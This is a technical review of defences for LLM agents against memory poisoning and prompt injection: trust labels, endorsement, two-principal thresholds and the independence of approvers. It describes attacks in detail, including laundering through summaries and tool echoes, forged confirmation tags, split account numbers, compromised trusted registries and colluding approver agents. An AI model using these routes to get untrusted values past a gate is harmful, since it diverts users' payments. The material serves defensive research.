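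*Sightline* (2026) uses "label creep" to mean the spread of labels from inputs that didn't affect the result. Its method estimates which inputs mattered and keeps only their labels. On an agent built on Qwen3-8B, this removed half of the label creep, but it missed some flows (an episode miss rate of 3.9%). None of the 34 attack calls in the test got through a FIDES-style policy. That is encouraging, but 34 is a small number, and an estimate of what influenced a model can't give the certainty of the cautious rule.

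The boundary rule also has a gap, because it covers what the agent passes into a call but not how the tool's stored data got there. Suppose someone enters a false number through the registry's online form. The agent sends only the supplier's name, which is trusted, so the false number comes back with a trusted label. Costa and colleagues' formal rule also joins the labels of any stored data that the tool may read, so it would catch the false entry if entries from the form carried an untrusted label.

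### How the defences compare

Louck compared five classes of defence on eight models from six companies, with tasks from 12 areas such as payroll, healthcare and procurement. In a direct attack, the agent retrieved an untrusted item from memory unchanged. In a laundering attack, the item had first gone through one of the three transformations. Louck ran each type of attack 24 times on each model.

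| Defence | When it allows an action | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 84% | 68% |
| Content score | Any supporting item looks harmless, or two items agree | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | No surviving link leads back to an untrusted source | 0% | 47% |
| Capability tracking | Always for values from memory, which it assumes is clean | 84% | 68% |
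| Louck's TMA-NM | The value has no untrusted origin, or has enough independent trusted support | 0% | 0% |

A gate that blocked everything would also score zero, so Louck included legitimate actions with proper support. TMA-NM allowed all of them. When a legitimate action depended on an untrusted, uncorroborated source, TMA-NM asked the user to confirm.

Most of these percentages follow from the rules. Without a defence, the models carried out 74% of the attacks that used a summary, 68% of the tool echoes and 61% of the attacks that faked agreement, an average of 68%. The content score and capability tracking allowed every laundered action the models attempted, so they have the same average. Lineage stopped only the faked agreement, so its average is about 47%, the mean of 74, 68 and 0. The results show that the rules work as written, but they are weak evidence about real products. The undefended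 rates also come from models released in 2025 or earlier.

Louck describes the capability-tracking class as being in the style of CaMeL and FIDES, but the benchmark contains a simple rule rather than either system. The rule treats everything in long-term memory as clean, so it can't stop an attack that comes from memory. Louck presents this as the most favourable faithful version, since both systems were designed for a single session. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, object that failures in this configuration don't show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. Their objection is reasonable, because if a FIDES agent saved its labels along with its notes, a note from the fake website would still be untrusted when the agent read it again. In Jiang and colleagues' own design, all tool output enters memory as untrusted and stays untrusted until a person or a checking model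 confirms the exact value.

Louck modelled lineage more generously, giving it a perfect record of where each item came from, but the defence allowed an action when laundering left no clear link. On three models, Louck also tested a stricter version that refused whenever the origin was unclear. It cut successful attacks through the agent's own summaries from 78% to 0%, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was uncertain. Successful attacks through tool echoes stayed at 74%, because the last link did lead to a trusted tool and nothing in the record was unclear. Louck accepts that a lineage system could stop the echoes by carrying the original label through the tool, but it would then be using the same method as TMA-NM.

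Tests with other researchers' attacks are better evidence for TMA-NM. Louck reproduced four published methods of poisoning an agent's memory. These attacks succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a defence and in none of 1,152 runs with TMA-NM. In a further test, where agents took several steps and looked up information as they went, undefended agents acted on the attacker's value in 61.7% of 128 episodes, and agents with TMA-NM never did.

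### A correct label on false content

Louck's guarantees assume that the system always labels data with its true origin. The system determines the origin from the channel, so the channel has to be authenticated. The registry and the agent could each prove their identity with a certificate when they connect, or the registry could sign every response. Without such measures, an attacker could pose as the registry and have its own data labelled as trusted.

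Authentication doesn't help against an attacker who uses an administrator's stolen password to change a supplier's number in the registry itself. The agent sends the supplier's name to the real registry over a secure connection and gets the false number back. The boundary rule labels the number as trusted because the registry is on the list of authoritative sources and its only input, the supplier's name, was trusted. That label is correct, because the number did come from the registry, so a better rule for passing labels along wouldn't change it.

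*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) reports a similar limit for tools that websites offer to agents in a browser. Its origin check can't stop an attacker who shares an origin with legitimate tools, because every tool that registers there receives a valid credential. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) treats tool integrity and data-flow integrity as separate requirements, and the registry shows why a system needs both.

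Louck suggests that requiring two independent trusted parties limits the damage from a single compromised channel. But the paper's decision procedure applies that requirement only to values with an untrusted origin. If no untrusted item contributed to a value, the procedure allows the action immediately. No untrusted item contributed to the registry's false number, so the procedure doesn't require a second party and the €18,000 goes to the attacker. To stop this payment, the gate would have to require a second endorsement for trusted values as well.

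## Raising trust through two independent principals

A gate that requires a second endorsement needs rules for who may give that endorsement and what it changes. The labelling rules described so far can't provide these, because combining data under them never raises trust.

### Why a system must be able to raise labels

Suppose a company takes on a new supplier whose account number has arrived only by email. If labels can never rise, the agent can never pay that supplier. *APPA* proves that further reading can't clear a block caused by too little trust, because everything the agent reads either lowers its label or leaves it unchanged. Under APPA's rules, only an authority or program that the system's owners registered in advance can clear the block. An authority can approve the blocked call, and a program can transform the data or assign a label to data that nobody has assessed.

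The company could wait until the number is in its supplier registry, but a clerk would have to copy it there from the email. The registry would then return the number with a trusted label. In effect, the clerk would have raised the number's trust label, and the label system would have no record of who vouched for the number or why.

Explicitly raising an integrity label is called endorsement. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017), Cecchetti, Myers and Arden describe it as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. They consider noninterference, the guarantee that untrusted data never affects trusted results, too restrictive for most real systems. A login program, for example, has to let a stranger's password guess determine whether the stranger gets in. A program that can endorse data no longer has noninterference, so its designers need a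 weaker guarantee. In a later dissertation, Cecchetti describes two ways unrestricted endorsement can destroy a system's integrity when attackers violate its designers' unwritten assumptions.

### Labels with more than one guarantor

*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) introduced labels in which several parties each control a part, so that people who don't trust one another can share programs and data. Each label lists the data's owners and the readers each owner permits. In the label {o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}, owner o1 permits r1 and r2, and owner o2 permits r2 and r3, so only r2 can read the data. An owner can relax its own part of the label but not another owner's. Data drawn from several sources can therefore be released only when all its owners agree.

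In 1997, Myers and Liskov mentioned integrity only as a possible extension. They developed it in *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (2000). An integrity policy {o: w1, w2} is a guarantee by its owner, principal o, that only w1 and w2 can have affected the value. A label may contain several such policies, each an independent guarantee from its owner. A program can always drop a guarantee, because this only restricts how others may use the value. It can add one only with the authority of the principal that gives the guarantee.

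Suppose one account number carries a guarantee from the registry, and another carries guarantees from both the registry and the supplier's bank. A gate that requires only the registry's guarantee will accept either number. A gate that requires both guarantees will reject the number that has only the registry's. In lattice notation, if I(A) is the integrity label of data vouched for by A, then

I(A and B) = I(A) ⊓ I(B)

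The "meet", ⊓, is the counterpart of the join and gives the highest label that is no higher than either input. Since untrusted data is at the top of this order, a lower label means more trust. Data that both principals vouch for is therefore at least as trusted as data that either one vouches for alone.

This is the reverse of a label that lists everyone who could have written a document, where each extra name adds someone who might have corrupted the text. Cecchetti and colleagues' notation distinguishes the two cases. A ∧ B is a principal with the combined authority of A and B, and data that both guarantee has its integrity, which is stronger than A's alone. A ∨ B has only the authority they share, so data that either could have altered has integrity weaker than A's alone.

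Zheng, Chong and colleagues (2003), in *Using Replication and Partitioning to Build Secure Distributed Systems*, built this into a compiler that splits one program across several computers, or hosts. In their example, Alice commits to a sealed bid that she will later reveal to Bob. Both need to trust the record of whether she has committed, but Alice trusts only her host and Bob trusts only his. The compiler puts a copy of the record on each host, and the program treats the record as valid only when the copies agree. Each person trusts one of the copies, so both can trust the value when the copies match.

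The compiled program applies the same reasoning to requests. When hosts h1 to hn ask for an action a, another host can safely carry it out if

I(h1) ⊓ … ⊓ I(hn) ⊑ I(a)

where ⊑ means "is at least as trusted as". If a request arrives from h1 and h1 isn't trusted enough by itself, the receiving host holds the request until h2 sends the same one. An attacker can corrupt a result only by compromising hosts whose combined integrity is high enough to produce it. The price is that one compromised host can halt the computation by disagreeing.

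Zheng and colleagues call their notion of integrity weak because it means only that the hosts ran the program as written. If a clerk had entered a false number in the supplier registry, two faithful copies would contain the same false number. To endorse a fact about the outside world, the endorsers need separate knowledge of that fact as well as separate machines.

Agreement also gives less authority than the notation A ∧ B suggests. Mondal, Algehed and Arden, in *Applying consensus and replication securely with FLAQR*, point out that a principal with the full authority of Alice and Bob could write anything on their behalf, whereas Alice and Bob trust an agreed value only because they agree on it. They therefore give agreed values a separate label, A ⊞ B, which ranks below A ∧ B. In the supplier example, two endorsements of an account number justify using that number but not trusting anything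 else the registry and the bank return.

Mondal and colleagues also show how easily a programmer can get such a check wrong. Their sample program asks three computers for a bank balance and accepts any answer that two of them give. If the programmer mistypes one variable name, the program compares the answer from one computer, Bob, with itself, and can then accept whatever balance Bob gives, even when the other two agree on a different one. Mondal and colleagues propose building the comparison into the programming language so that programmers don't have to write it each time. Myers (2014), in *A Language-Based Approach to Secure Quorum Replication*, had already combined this kind of voting with information-flow labels to protect availability as well as secrecy and integrity.

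### Restricting who can trigger an endorsement

An attacker who can make a system endorse the wrong data doesn't need to forge a label. Researchers had earlier met a similar problem with declassification, the release of information derived from secrets. Most useful programs declassify some information, and an attacker may try to make them release more. Robust declassification requires that attackers can't influence what a program releases or the decision to release it. If one attack fails to reveal a secret, every other attack must also fail to reveal it.

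This condition leaves a gap in programs that also endorse data. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) gives the example of a secret input with low integrity. The attacker can't influence the declassification, but may be able to influence the input and so affect how much the program reveals.

Cecchetti and colleagues close the gap with a condition they call transparent endorsement, which allows a program to endorse data only if whoever supplied the data could have read it. Their example is a login program that endorses the user's guess, compares it with the stored password and reveals whether they match. In earlier security-typed languages, faulty or malicious code could pass the stored password to the checker as the guess. The checker would compare the password with itself, find a match and admit an attacker who didn't know it. Transparent endorsement rules this out because the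 attacker couldn't have read the supposed guess. A program that satisfies both this condition and robust declassification has nonmalleable information flow.

Louck presents TMA-NM, the memory defence described in the previous section, as an application of this theory to agents. Louck explains transparent endorsement as a rule that only a principal trusted on the data may raise its label, and that untrusted data can never be used to justify raising its own label. This rule is sensible, but it differs from the condition Cecchetti and colleagues defined. Their condition concerns secrets and has little bearing on the payment, because a supplier's account number isn't secret.

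Their system also lets a program endorse data only at a point that untrusted data did not cause it to reach, and this requirement is more relevant to agents. Agents can easily break it, because a model may decide what to do next just after reading an attacker's website. If the model can call an endorsement function at any time, the attacker can put an instruction to call it on the website.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, address code that the model writes itself. They present the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. When the model replies with code, the code runs at the label of the conversation that produced it. If the model has read an untrusted web page, ordinary computation in its code can produce only untrusted results. Raising a label requires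 an explicit `endorse` expression, which a reviewer can find in the program.

Garby and colleagues contrast this with designs that silently relax their own rules, such as FIDES with its exception for yes-or-no answers. In a given run, nobody can tell whether such an answer is a harmless exception or an attack. Garby and colleagues also prove that using `endorse` to raise integrity leaves a program's guarantees about secrets intact.

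An agent written in the calculus resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. This is strong evidence that it can resist injected instructions. The proofs limit what else a mistaken endorsement can damage, but they can't ensure that an endorsed account number is correct. The system still needs some way of deciding when an endorsement is justified.

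### Louck's decision procedure, step by step

Louck's answer is to count endorsers. When the agent proposes a consequential action, a program outside the model goes through these steps:

1. Find the value that matters for security, such as the payee, the recipient of a message or the new value of a setting.
2. Collect every untrusted item from memory that led the agent to that value.
3. If there are no such items, allow the action.
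4. Otherwise, count the independent trusted principals that confirm the value.
5. If there are at least two, raise the labels of the untrusted items and allow the action.
6. If there are fewer, check for a fresh user authorisation for this exact action. If there is one, use it up and allow the action.
7. Otherwise, refuse.

In practice, a refusal for lack of endorsers leads to a request for the user's confirmation, so a legitimate payment can still go ahead.

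Suppose the agent has saved an account number from an emailed invoice, and the user now asks it to pay the €18,000. The payment depends on that number, which came from an untrusted email, so the program counts the trusted sources that endorse it. If the registry has the same number and no other trusted source can confirm it, the count is one and the user has to authorise the payment.

If the supplier's bank also runs a service that confirms account details, that brings the count of independent principals to two. The payment goes ahead without a question, and the account number on the invoice gets a higher trust label. Nothing in Louck's design lowers that label later, so if the supplier closes the account, the old number presumably remains endorsed until somebody removes it.

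An attacker who knows how the procedure works might send a false invoice with "[Bank-confirmed]" beside the account number. The program counts endorsers by the channel their statements arrive through, and this statement came in the attacker's email. Neither the bank's service nor the registry confirms the number, so the count is zero. Louck tested forgeries like this on eight models. The attacks succeeded in 22.2% of runs without a defence, in 12.9% when a language model judged whether each item looked malicious, and in none with TMA-NM.

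The procedure as written checks one value per action. If the amount also came from the invoice, it would need its own check, because two endorsements of the account number would not show that the supplier was owed €18,000 rather than €1,800.

### When a trusted tool is the only source

Step 3 explains why a false number from the compromised registry gets through. The user named the supplier and a trusted tool returned the number, so the program finds nothing untrusted among the number's sources.

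The program never checks whether two principals support the number. Even if the bank's confirmation service is connected and would reject the number, the program doesn't consult it. The program also ignores a genuine invoice with the correct number in the agent's memory, because that invoice doesn't support the number the agent is about to use.

An untrusted document that matches the registry makes the check stricter. If the attacker also emailed a false invoice with the same number, and the agent relied on it, the value would depend on an untrusted item and the program would count endorsers. Only the compromised registry would endorse the number, and the bank would not, so the payment would need the user's approval. An attacker who controls the registry is therefore better off not sending an invoice.

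The endorser count can also apply by accident. If the agent takes the supplier's name from an email, the boundary rule marks the registry's answer as untrusted, so the program requires endorsers for that answer. Whether the count catches the compromised registry depends on how the agent learned the supplier's name.

Louck acknowledges part of the problem by naming a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk. The claim that two independent sources limit the damage holds only if the compromised tool endorses a value that came from an untrusted source. When the value comes from the tool itself, the claim conflicts with the paper's list of limitations, which says that the agent acts on values from a trusted tool without any prompt.

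Louck tested compromised principals and found that, with a threshold of two, a single compromised endorser never got an attack through. In that experiment, the attacker made a trusted principal endorse a malicious value. Under the published procedure, such an endorsement matters only if an untrusted item also influenced the value. The test therefore supports requiring two endorsements when the program counts them, but it doesn't cover a payment influenced only by trusted items, for which the program never starts counting.

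Step 3 has another weakness, which doesn't require a compromised tool. The program has to work out which items led the agent to a value, and if it misses one, the value appears to have no untrusted origin. Louck gives the example of an agent that assembles a value from several untrusted fragments. An attacker could put half of an account number in one note and half in another, and the model could join them in its own reasoning, so no single item would contain the whole number. If the fragments pass through a tool call that the program monitors, the program marks the result as untrusted, but it may miss a value that the model assembles without calling a tool. The procedure would then allow that value, because it allows whatever it can't trace to an untrusted item.

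### What the three theorems cover

Louck supports the design with three theorems, none of which exposed the gap. All three concern a property called Sec, which requires that no item of untrusted origin lead to a consequential action unless at least k independent trusted principals endorse it or the user freshly authorises that action.

The theorems apply to Louck's small three-slot model of an agent's memory, with a threshold of k = 2. Louck wrote it in TLA+, a language for describing how systems change step by step, and checked it with a program called TLC. Within the model, the theorems are:

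- T1: A gate that decides by an item's content, or by a link derived from the content, can't guarantee Sec.
- T2: A system that doesn't bind each item to its origin when storing it can't guarantee Sec either.
- T3: If the gate binds authority to origin and raises it only through k independent trusted principals or a fresh user authorisation, laundering can't raise an item's authority. Sec then holds in all 3,270 states that the model can reach.

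A real agent has far more than three memories, so Louck also used an inductive invariant, a condition that stays true after every possible step. The invariant combines Sec with some bookkeeping conditions, such as that an item behind an action must exist. TLC started from every state of the model that satisfies the invariant, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that no single step breaks it.

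Louck then argues by hand that the size of the memory makes no difference. Writing an item only fills an empty slot, so it can't change one that has already led to an action. Paraphrasing alters an item's text and links, which the gate ignores. Raising a label requires at least two independent trusted principals. An item can lead to an action only when Sec's condition holds for it. None of these points depends on the number of slots or sessions. The argument is convincing for a system this simple, but Louck leaves a machine-checked proof for arbitrary sizes to future work. Louck also tested the program itself on 120 configurations of the gate and 64 sets of endorsers.

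These results make it unlikely that an attacker can get an untrusted item past the gate through some sequence of steps. They don't cover the compromised registry, because Sec restricts only items of untrusted origin. A state in which the agent has paid the attacker based on the registry's output satisfies Sec, so TLC would not report it as an error however large the model was. To find this attack, Louck would have to model a trusted tool that returns false data and state a property that forbids acting on that tool's output alone.

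### What happened when Louck removed endorsement

The experiments have a similar gap. Louck switched off one part of TMA-NM at a time and repeated the attacks on all eight models. The attacks were blatant, disguised, or written by someone who knew the defence and forged endorsements. The table gives averages over the models.

| Version | Blatant attacks that succeeded | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Forged endorsements that succeeded | Utility on legitimate tasks |
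|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Full TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Without binding to origin | 44% | 28% | 22% | 96% |
| Without endorsement | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Without the log of decisions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Without the binding to origin, TMA-NM was no better than no defence. Removing endorsement let no attacks through, but utility fell from 96% to 77% because the agent could no longer act on outside information that trusted sources had confirmed. The drop depends on how many test tasks needed such information, so it might be larger or smaller at another company.

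In these tests, the two-principal rule made the agent more useful and had no measurable effect on security. The gate already refused every untrusted value, and endorsement let the legitimate ones through. Requiring a second endorsement matters when an attacker can produce the first. No attacker in this experiment controlled a trusted principal, so none could obtain even one genuine endorsement, and the tests don't show whether requiring two endorsers is safer than requiring one.

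### Counting endorsers for every value

The simplest repair is to remove step 3 for consequential actions, so that the program counts endorsers regardless of the value's label. The registry would count as one endorser of its own number, and the program would look for another. An attacker who controlled only the registry could not supply a second endorsement. The bank's service would not confirm the false number, so the payment would wait for the user's approval. The change would also help with values assembled from fragments, because the program would no longer approve a value just because it failed to trace it.

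Requiring two principals causes more interruptions. In Louck's tests with a threshold of two, the gate automatically approved every legitimate action that had two or more endorsers and none that had only one. Those tests concerned untrusted values. The repaired rule would also stop automatic approval of every routine payment whose account number exists only in the registry, all of which now go through without a question. The burden depends mainly on how often companies have two independent trusted sources for routine actions, and Louck has no figures on this.

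A company could reduce the burden by checking an account number only when it is new or has changed. The gate would keep its own list of suppliers and their endorsed numbers, and would allow a payment if the number from the registry matched the list. A new or changed number would need two endorsements before it joined the list. The company would have to keep the list outside the registry and under separate credentials, because an attacker who could edit both could change the number and its endorsement together.

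## How many compromises a threshold withstands, and why independence decides it

A gate that counts endorsers for every value stops an attacker who controls only the supplier registry, but not one who also controls the bank's confirmation service. The company could require three endorsements, or five, but more of its legitimate payments would then have to wait. The extra endorsements help only if an attacker has to take over each endorser separately.

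### The smallest group that can approve a false value

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, define the authority cut of an action as the size of the smallest group of principals whose joint approval is enough for it:

κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q in 𝒬(x)

Here x is the action, 𝒬(x) is the collection of groups that may approve it, and |Q| is the number of principals in a group Q. If one signature is enough, the cut is one. If any two of three principals can together approve the action, the cut is two. In general, a k-of-n threshold has a cut of k.

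The definition is useful for rules with exceptions. Suppose the company requires the registry and the bank to endorse every account number, but lets the finance director approve a payment alone when the bank's service is down. The director alone is a sufficient group, so the cut is one. Louck's decision procedure also has a cut of one, because a fresh authorisation from the user can replace the two endorsers. Louck assumes that the attacker doesn't control the channel that carries this authorisation.

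An attacker who controls fewer principals than the cut can't assemble a valid approval for a false claim if several assumptions hold. Zhu and colleagues assume that each principal controls its own credentials, that nobody can forge or share them, that principals outside the attacker's control don't sign false claims, and that the program checking the signatures works correctly. If two principals keep their keys on one server, the attacker may need to break into only that server. If a clerk and her colleague both believe a forged letter from the supplier, the attacker doesn't need to compromise anyone.

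### How many principals a company needs

Suppose the company wants to withstand f compromised principals. All f of them can endorse the attacker's number, so the threshold has to be higher than f:

k ≥ f + 1

Compromised principals can also refuse to endorse a correct number. That leaves n − f honest principals, who have to be able to reach the threshold without help:

n − f ≥ k, and therefore n ≥ 2f + 1

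The company needs three principals and a threshold of two to prevent one compromised principal from getting a false number approved or blocking every payment. To prevent two compromised principals from doing either, it needs five principals and a threshold of three. If there are only two principals and both must agree, one compromised principal can't get a false number approved but can still block every payment.

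*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies standard bounds from distributed computing to AI systems that check an agent's actions. In the paper, an approval rule is safe if it never lets a bad action through and live if it never blocks a good one. When any f of n approvers may fail, a rule can be both safe and live only if n is greater than 2f. The requirement rises to n greater than 3f if the agent can show different versions of an action to different approvers. A gate can prevent this by taking one copy of the action and forwarding it to every approver.

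### A worked example

Suppose each source of account numbers has a 2% chance of being under an attacker's control when the agent makes a payment, and the sources fail independently. If the gate relies on one source, the attacker can direct the payment 2% of the time. If two sources have to agree, the attacker must control both, and the chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%.

With two-of-three, the attacker can succeed by controlling exactly two sources, in any of three combinations, or all three:

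3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.001184, or about 0.12%

This is three times the risk of two-of-two, because the attacker has three pairs to choose from. In return, the company can still pay when one source is down. If each source answers 95% of the time, a two-of-two rule gets both answers only 90.25% of the time, while a two-of-three rule gets at least two answers 99.3% of the time. If the gate refers every payment with a missing endorsement to the user, two-of-two refers nearly one payment in ten because of outages alone.

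Now add a 0.5% chance that an attacker takes over something upstream that all the sources depend on, such as a data provider. Two-of-three then fails whenever the upstream source fails, and also in 0.12% of the remaining cases:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.001184 = 0.0062, or about 0.62%

| Rule | Attacker controls enough sources, if they are independent | The same, with a 0.5% shared cause | Enough sources answer |
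|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 2% | 2.49% | 95% |
| Two of two | 0.04% | 0.54% | 90.25% |
| Two of three | 0.12% | 0.62% | 99.3% |
| Three of three | 0.0008% | 0.50% | 85.7% |

The shared cause barely matters when the gate relies on one source, but it makes a two-of-three threshold about five times as risky. Requiring three endorsements instead of two adds almost no benefit, because the risk can't fall below 0.5% however many endorsements the gate needs. The company would gain more by removing the shared dependency.

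Reliability engineers describe this situation with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same measure to AI systems that review one another. In the example, each source has a 2.49% total chance of compromise, of which 0.5 percentage points come from the shared cause, so the beta factor is about 0.2.

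The percentages are invented, and the calculation treats compromises as accidents. A real attacker who already holds one endorsement has a strong reason to go after the second, so even sources with nothing in common may not fail independently.

### Tests with compromised endorsers

In Louck's tests on three models, no attack with a single compromised endorser got past the gate at k = 2. When two principals were independently compromised, 67% of attacks succeeded, and raising k to three brought the rate back to 0%. The other third of the attacks at k = 2 probably failed because the models never proposed the attacker's action, since the gate had all the endorsements it required.

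Louck then compromised two principals that shared an upstream domain, for example two services run by the same vendor. A monitor that counted every endorser let 67% of the attacks through, while a monitor that counted only one endorser per domain let none through. Both used the same threshold and faced the same attack, so the difference came from checking whether the endorsers were independent.

That check depends on an accurate record of who belongs to which domain, which the monitor had in the test. A real company may not know that its registry and a confirmation service buy their data from the same provider, and Louck names such hidden dependencies as the main remaining risk to the count.

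In another test, Louck varied the threshold and the number of independent endorsers available for a legitimate action. For each combination, the gate either allowed every action automatically or referred every one to the user.

| Endorsers available | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Automatic | User asked | User asked | User asked |
| Two | Automatic | Automatic | User asked | User asked |
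| Three | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | User asked |
| Four | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

The gate follows a fixed rule, so the results are exactly what the rule implies. Raising the threshold can reduce the number of payments a company can automate. A company with two good sources for most account numbers can automate those payments at k = 2 but not at k = 3. The test doesn't show how much security a higher threshold adds, because the attacker controlled no trusted principal and the attacks therefore failed at every threshold, including k = 1.

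Louck recommends choosing k according to the damage an action could do. Two endorsers are enough for routine, reversible actions. Large payments, permission changes and bulk data transfers should need at least three, and the most dangerous actions should need a fresh authorisation from the user.

### How models respond to a threshold

A gate can enforce a threshold whatever the model does. But a model that ignores the rule will keep requesting actions the gate has to block, and an overcautious model may not act even with a valid approval.

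Zhu and colleagues studied this with tasks such as reimbursing an expense. The agent received a claim that somebody had approved the expense, along with a description of the signatures. A record hidden from the agent determined whether the claim was true. The researchers varied the approval rule and the number of principals the attacker controlled. The table shows how often two models requested the action when the claim was false. A gate can still refuse these requests.

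| Model | Approval rule | No principal compromised | One compromised | Two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | One signer | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Two specified signers | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Any two of three | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | One signer | 50% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Two specified signers | 50% | 63.3% | 70% |
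| Nemotron 3 Super | Any two of three | 40% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Claude requested the action only when the attacker controlled enough principals to produce a valid approval. Nemotron requested it in 40% to 50% of cases even when the attacker controlled none of them, so a company using that model would depend entirely on the gate.

Under the two-of-three rule, Claude requested the action in 3.3% of cases where the claim was false and 0.8% of cases where it was true. Because it almost never acted under that rule, its low rate on false claims is little evidence that it can resist attackers. The authority cut is two whether the rule specifies both signers or accepts any two of three, so the cut can't explain why Claude behaved so differently under the two rules. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a quorum may make an agent less useful. Only one model was affected, so the cause could also be something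 about how the experiment presented the rule.

In a second experiment, with 80 tasks, Llama 4 Maverick behaved as the authority cut predicts. No false claim led to an executed action below the cut, and every false claim did at the cut, where Llama also completed every legitimate task. However, Llama was the only model to pass the preliminary behaviour test required for inclusion. In a separate experiment without a gate, it chose the protected action for 98.3% of unsigned false claims. The second experiment therefore confirms that the mechanism works, but not that Llama generally respects approval rules.

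### What independence requires

The authority cut counts principals, but an attacker cares more about how many separate things they have to break. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of two reviewers who each query a different service and must both approve. If both services read from one database, an attacker can mislead both reviewers by corrupting that database instead of compromising each service.

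He and Yu propose counting causes instead. For each thing that could fail, such as a database, a tool or a data feed, they list the approvers it can reach. They then find the smallest number of causes that together reach enough approvers to meet the threshold. If one cause can reach at most r approvers and the rule requires k approvals, that number is at least k/r, rounded up, and at most k. For example, if the rule requires five approvals and no cause can reach more than two approvers, at least three separate causes must fail.

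This count may be too high if the list of causes is incomplete, because adding a missing dependency can only lower the count or leave it unchanged. A company with incomplete records will therefore tend to think it is safer than it is.

For the supplier payment, several kinds of sharing can turn two endorsers into one:

- **Keys.** If the registry and the confirmation service keep their signing keys on the same server, whoever breaks into that server can sign for both.
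- **Administrators.** An employee who can reset the passwords of both services controls both, and so does anyone who steals that employee's account.
- **Data.** If both services take account numbers from the same provider, one false entry there produces two genuine endorsements.
- **Software.** Two services that install the same library will both run a malicious update to it.
- **Models.** Two agents built on the same language model may accept the same misleading document.

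Human approvers have a similar weakness if they all read the action from one screen that an attacker can alter.

Independence also requires that the endorsers don't make deals with each other. Two agents that have to approve each other's work can trade approvals, and separate keys and models don't prevent this. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies pairs of agents that can talk before judging each other's work and may promise to accept it.

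Sharing a source of evidence mattered more than sharing a model family in Zanolini's test of twelve small language models that checked proposed payments. The models came from four families, and one model from each family read each of three sources of evidence. Zanolini then attacked them with misleading evidence and persuasive text. Whenever an attack reliably got models to approve a fraudulent payment, it came through one source and fooled only models that read that source, not models from the same family that read a different one. Three leading commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, showed the same pattern.

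A company that gives the same invoice to four models from four developers therefore gains little protection against a forged invoice. Two models would protect it better if one checked the invoice and the other checked the company's own supplier records.

Zanolini used this result to design an approval rule. A rule that counts all votes equally needs at least five approvals, because an attacker who corrupts one source may fool all four models that read it. A rule that counts sources can approve a payment when any two models that read different sources agree. On new data, counting sources was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, but it blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%.

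The source rule could also block correct payments. One attack persuaded so many of the small models to reject a correct payment that the remaining approvers all read the same source. No rule using only those twelve models could have been both safe and live against every attack in the study. Adding an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the records solved the problem, because nobody can persuade such a program with text. These results concern payments that an approver can check against independent records, as in the supplier example.

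### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

Separate teams don't necessarily produce independent software. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. They then ran all the versions on one million random test cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

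Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. Given these failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests if their failures had been independent. They did so in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students made the same mistakes without copying one another. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. The shared faults appeared in versions from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead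 different people to the same error.

Knight and Leveson concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than predicted by a calculation that assumes the versions fail independently, but they didn't reject N-version programming. They limited their conclusion to the one small program they studied, and most of their programmers had little professional experience.

The question has become more relevant because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. If one model writes all the versions, they have even more in common than the students' programs did.

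Different language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another set, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

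A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. This pair shows how little a buyer can learn about two models' independence from the names of their developers.

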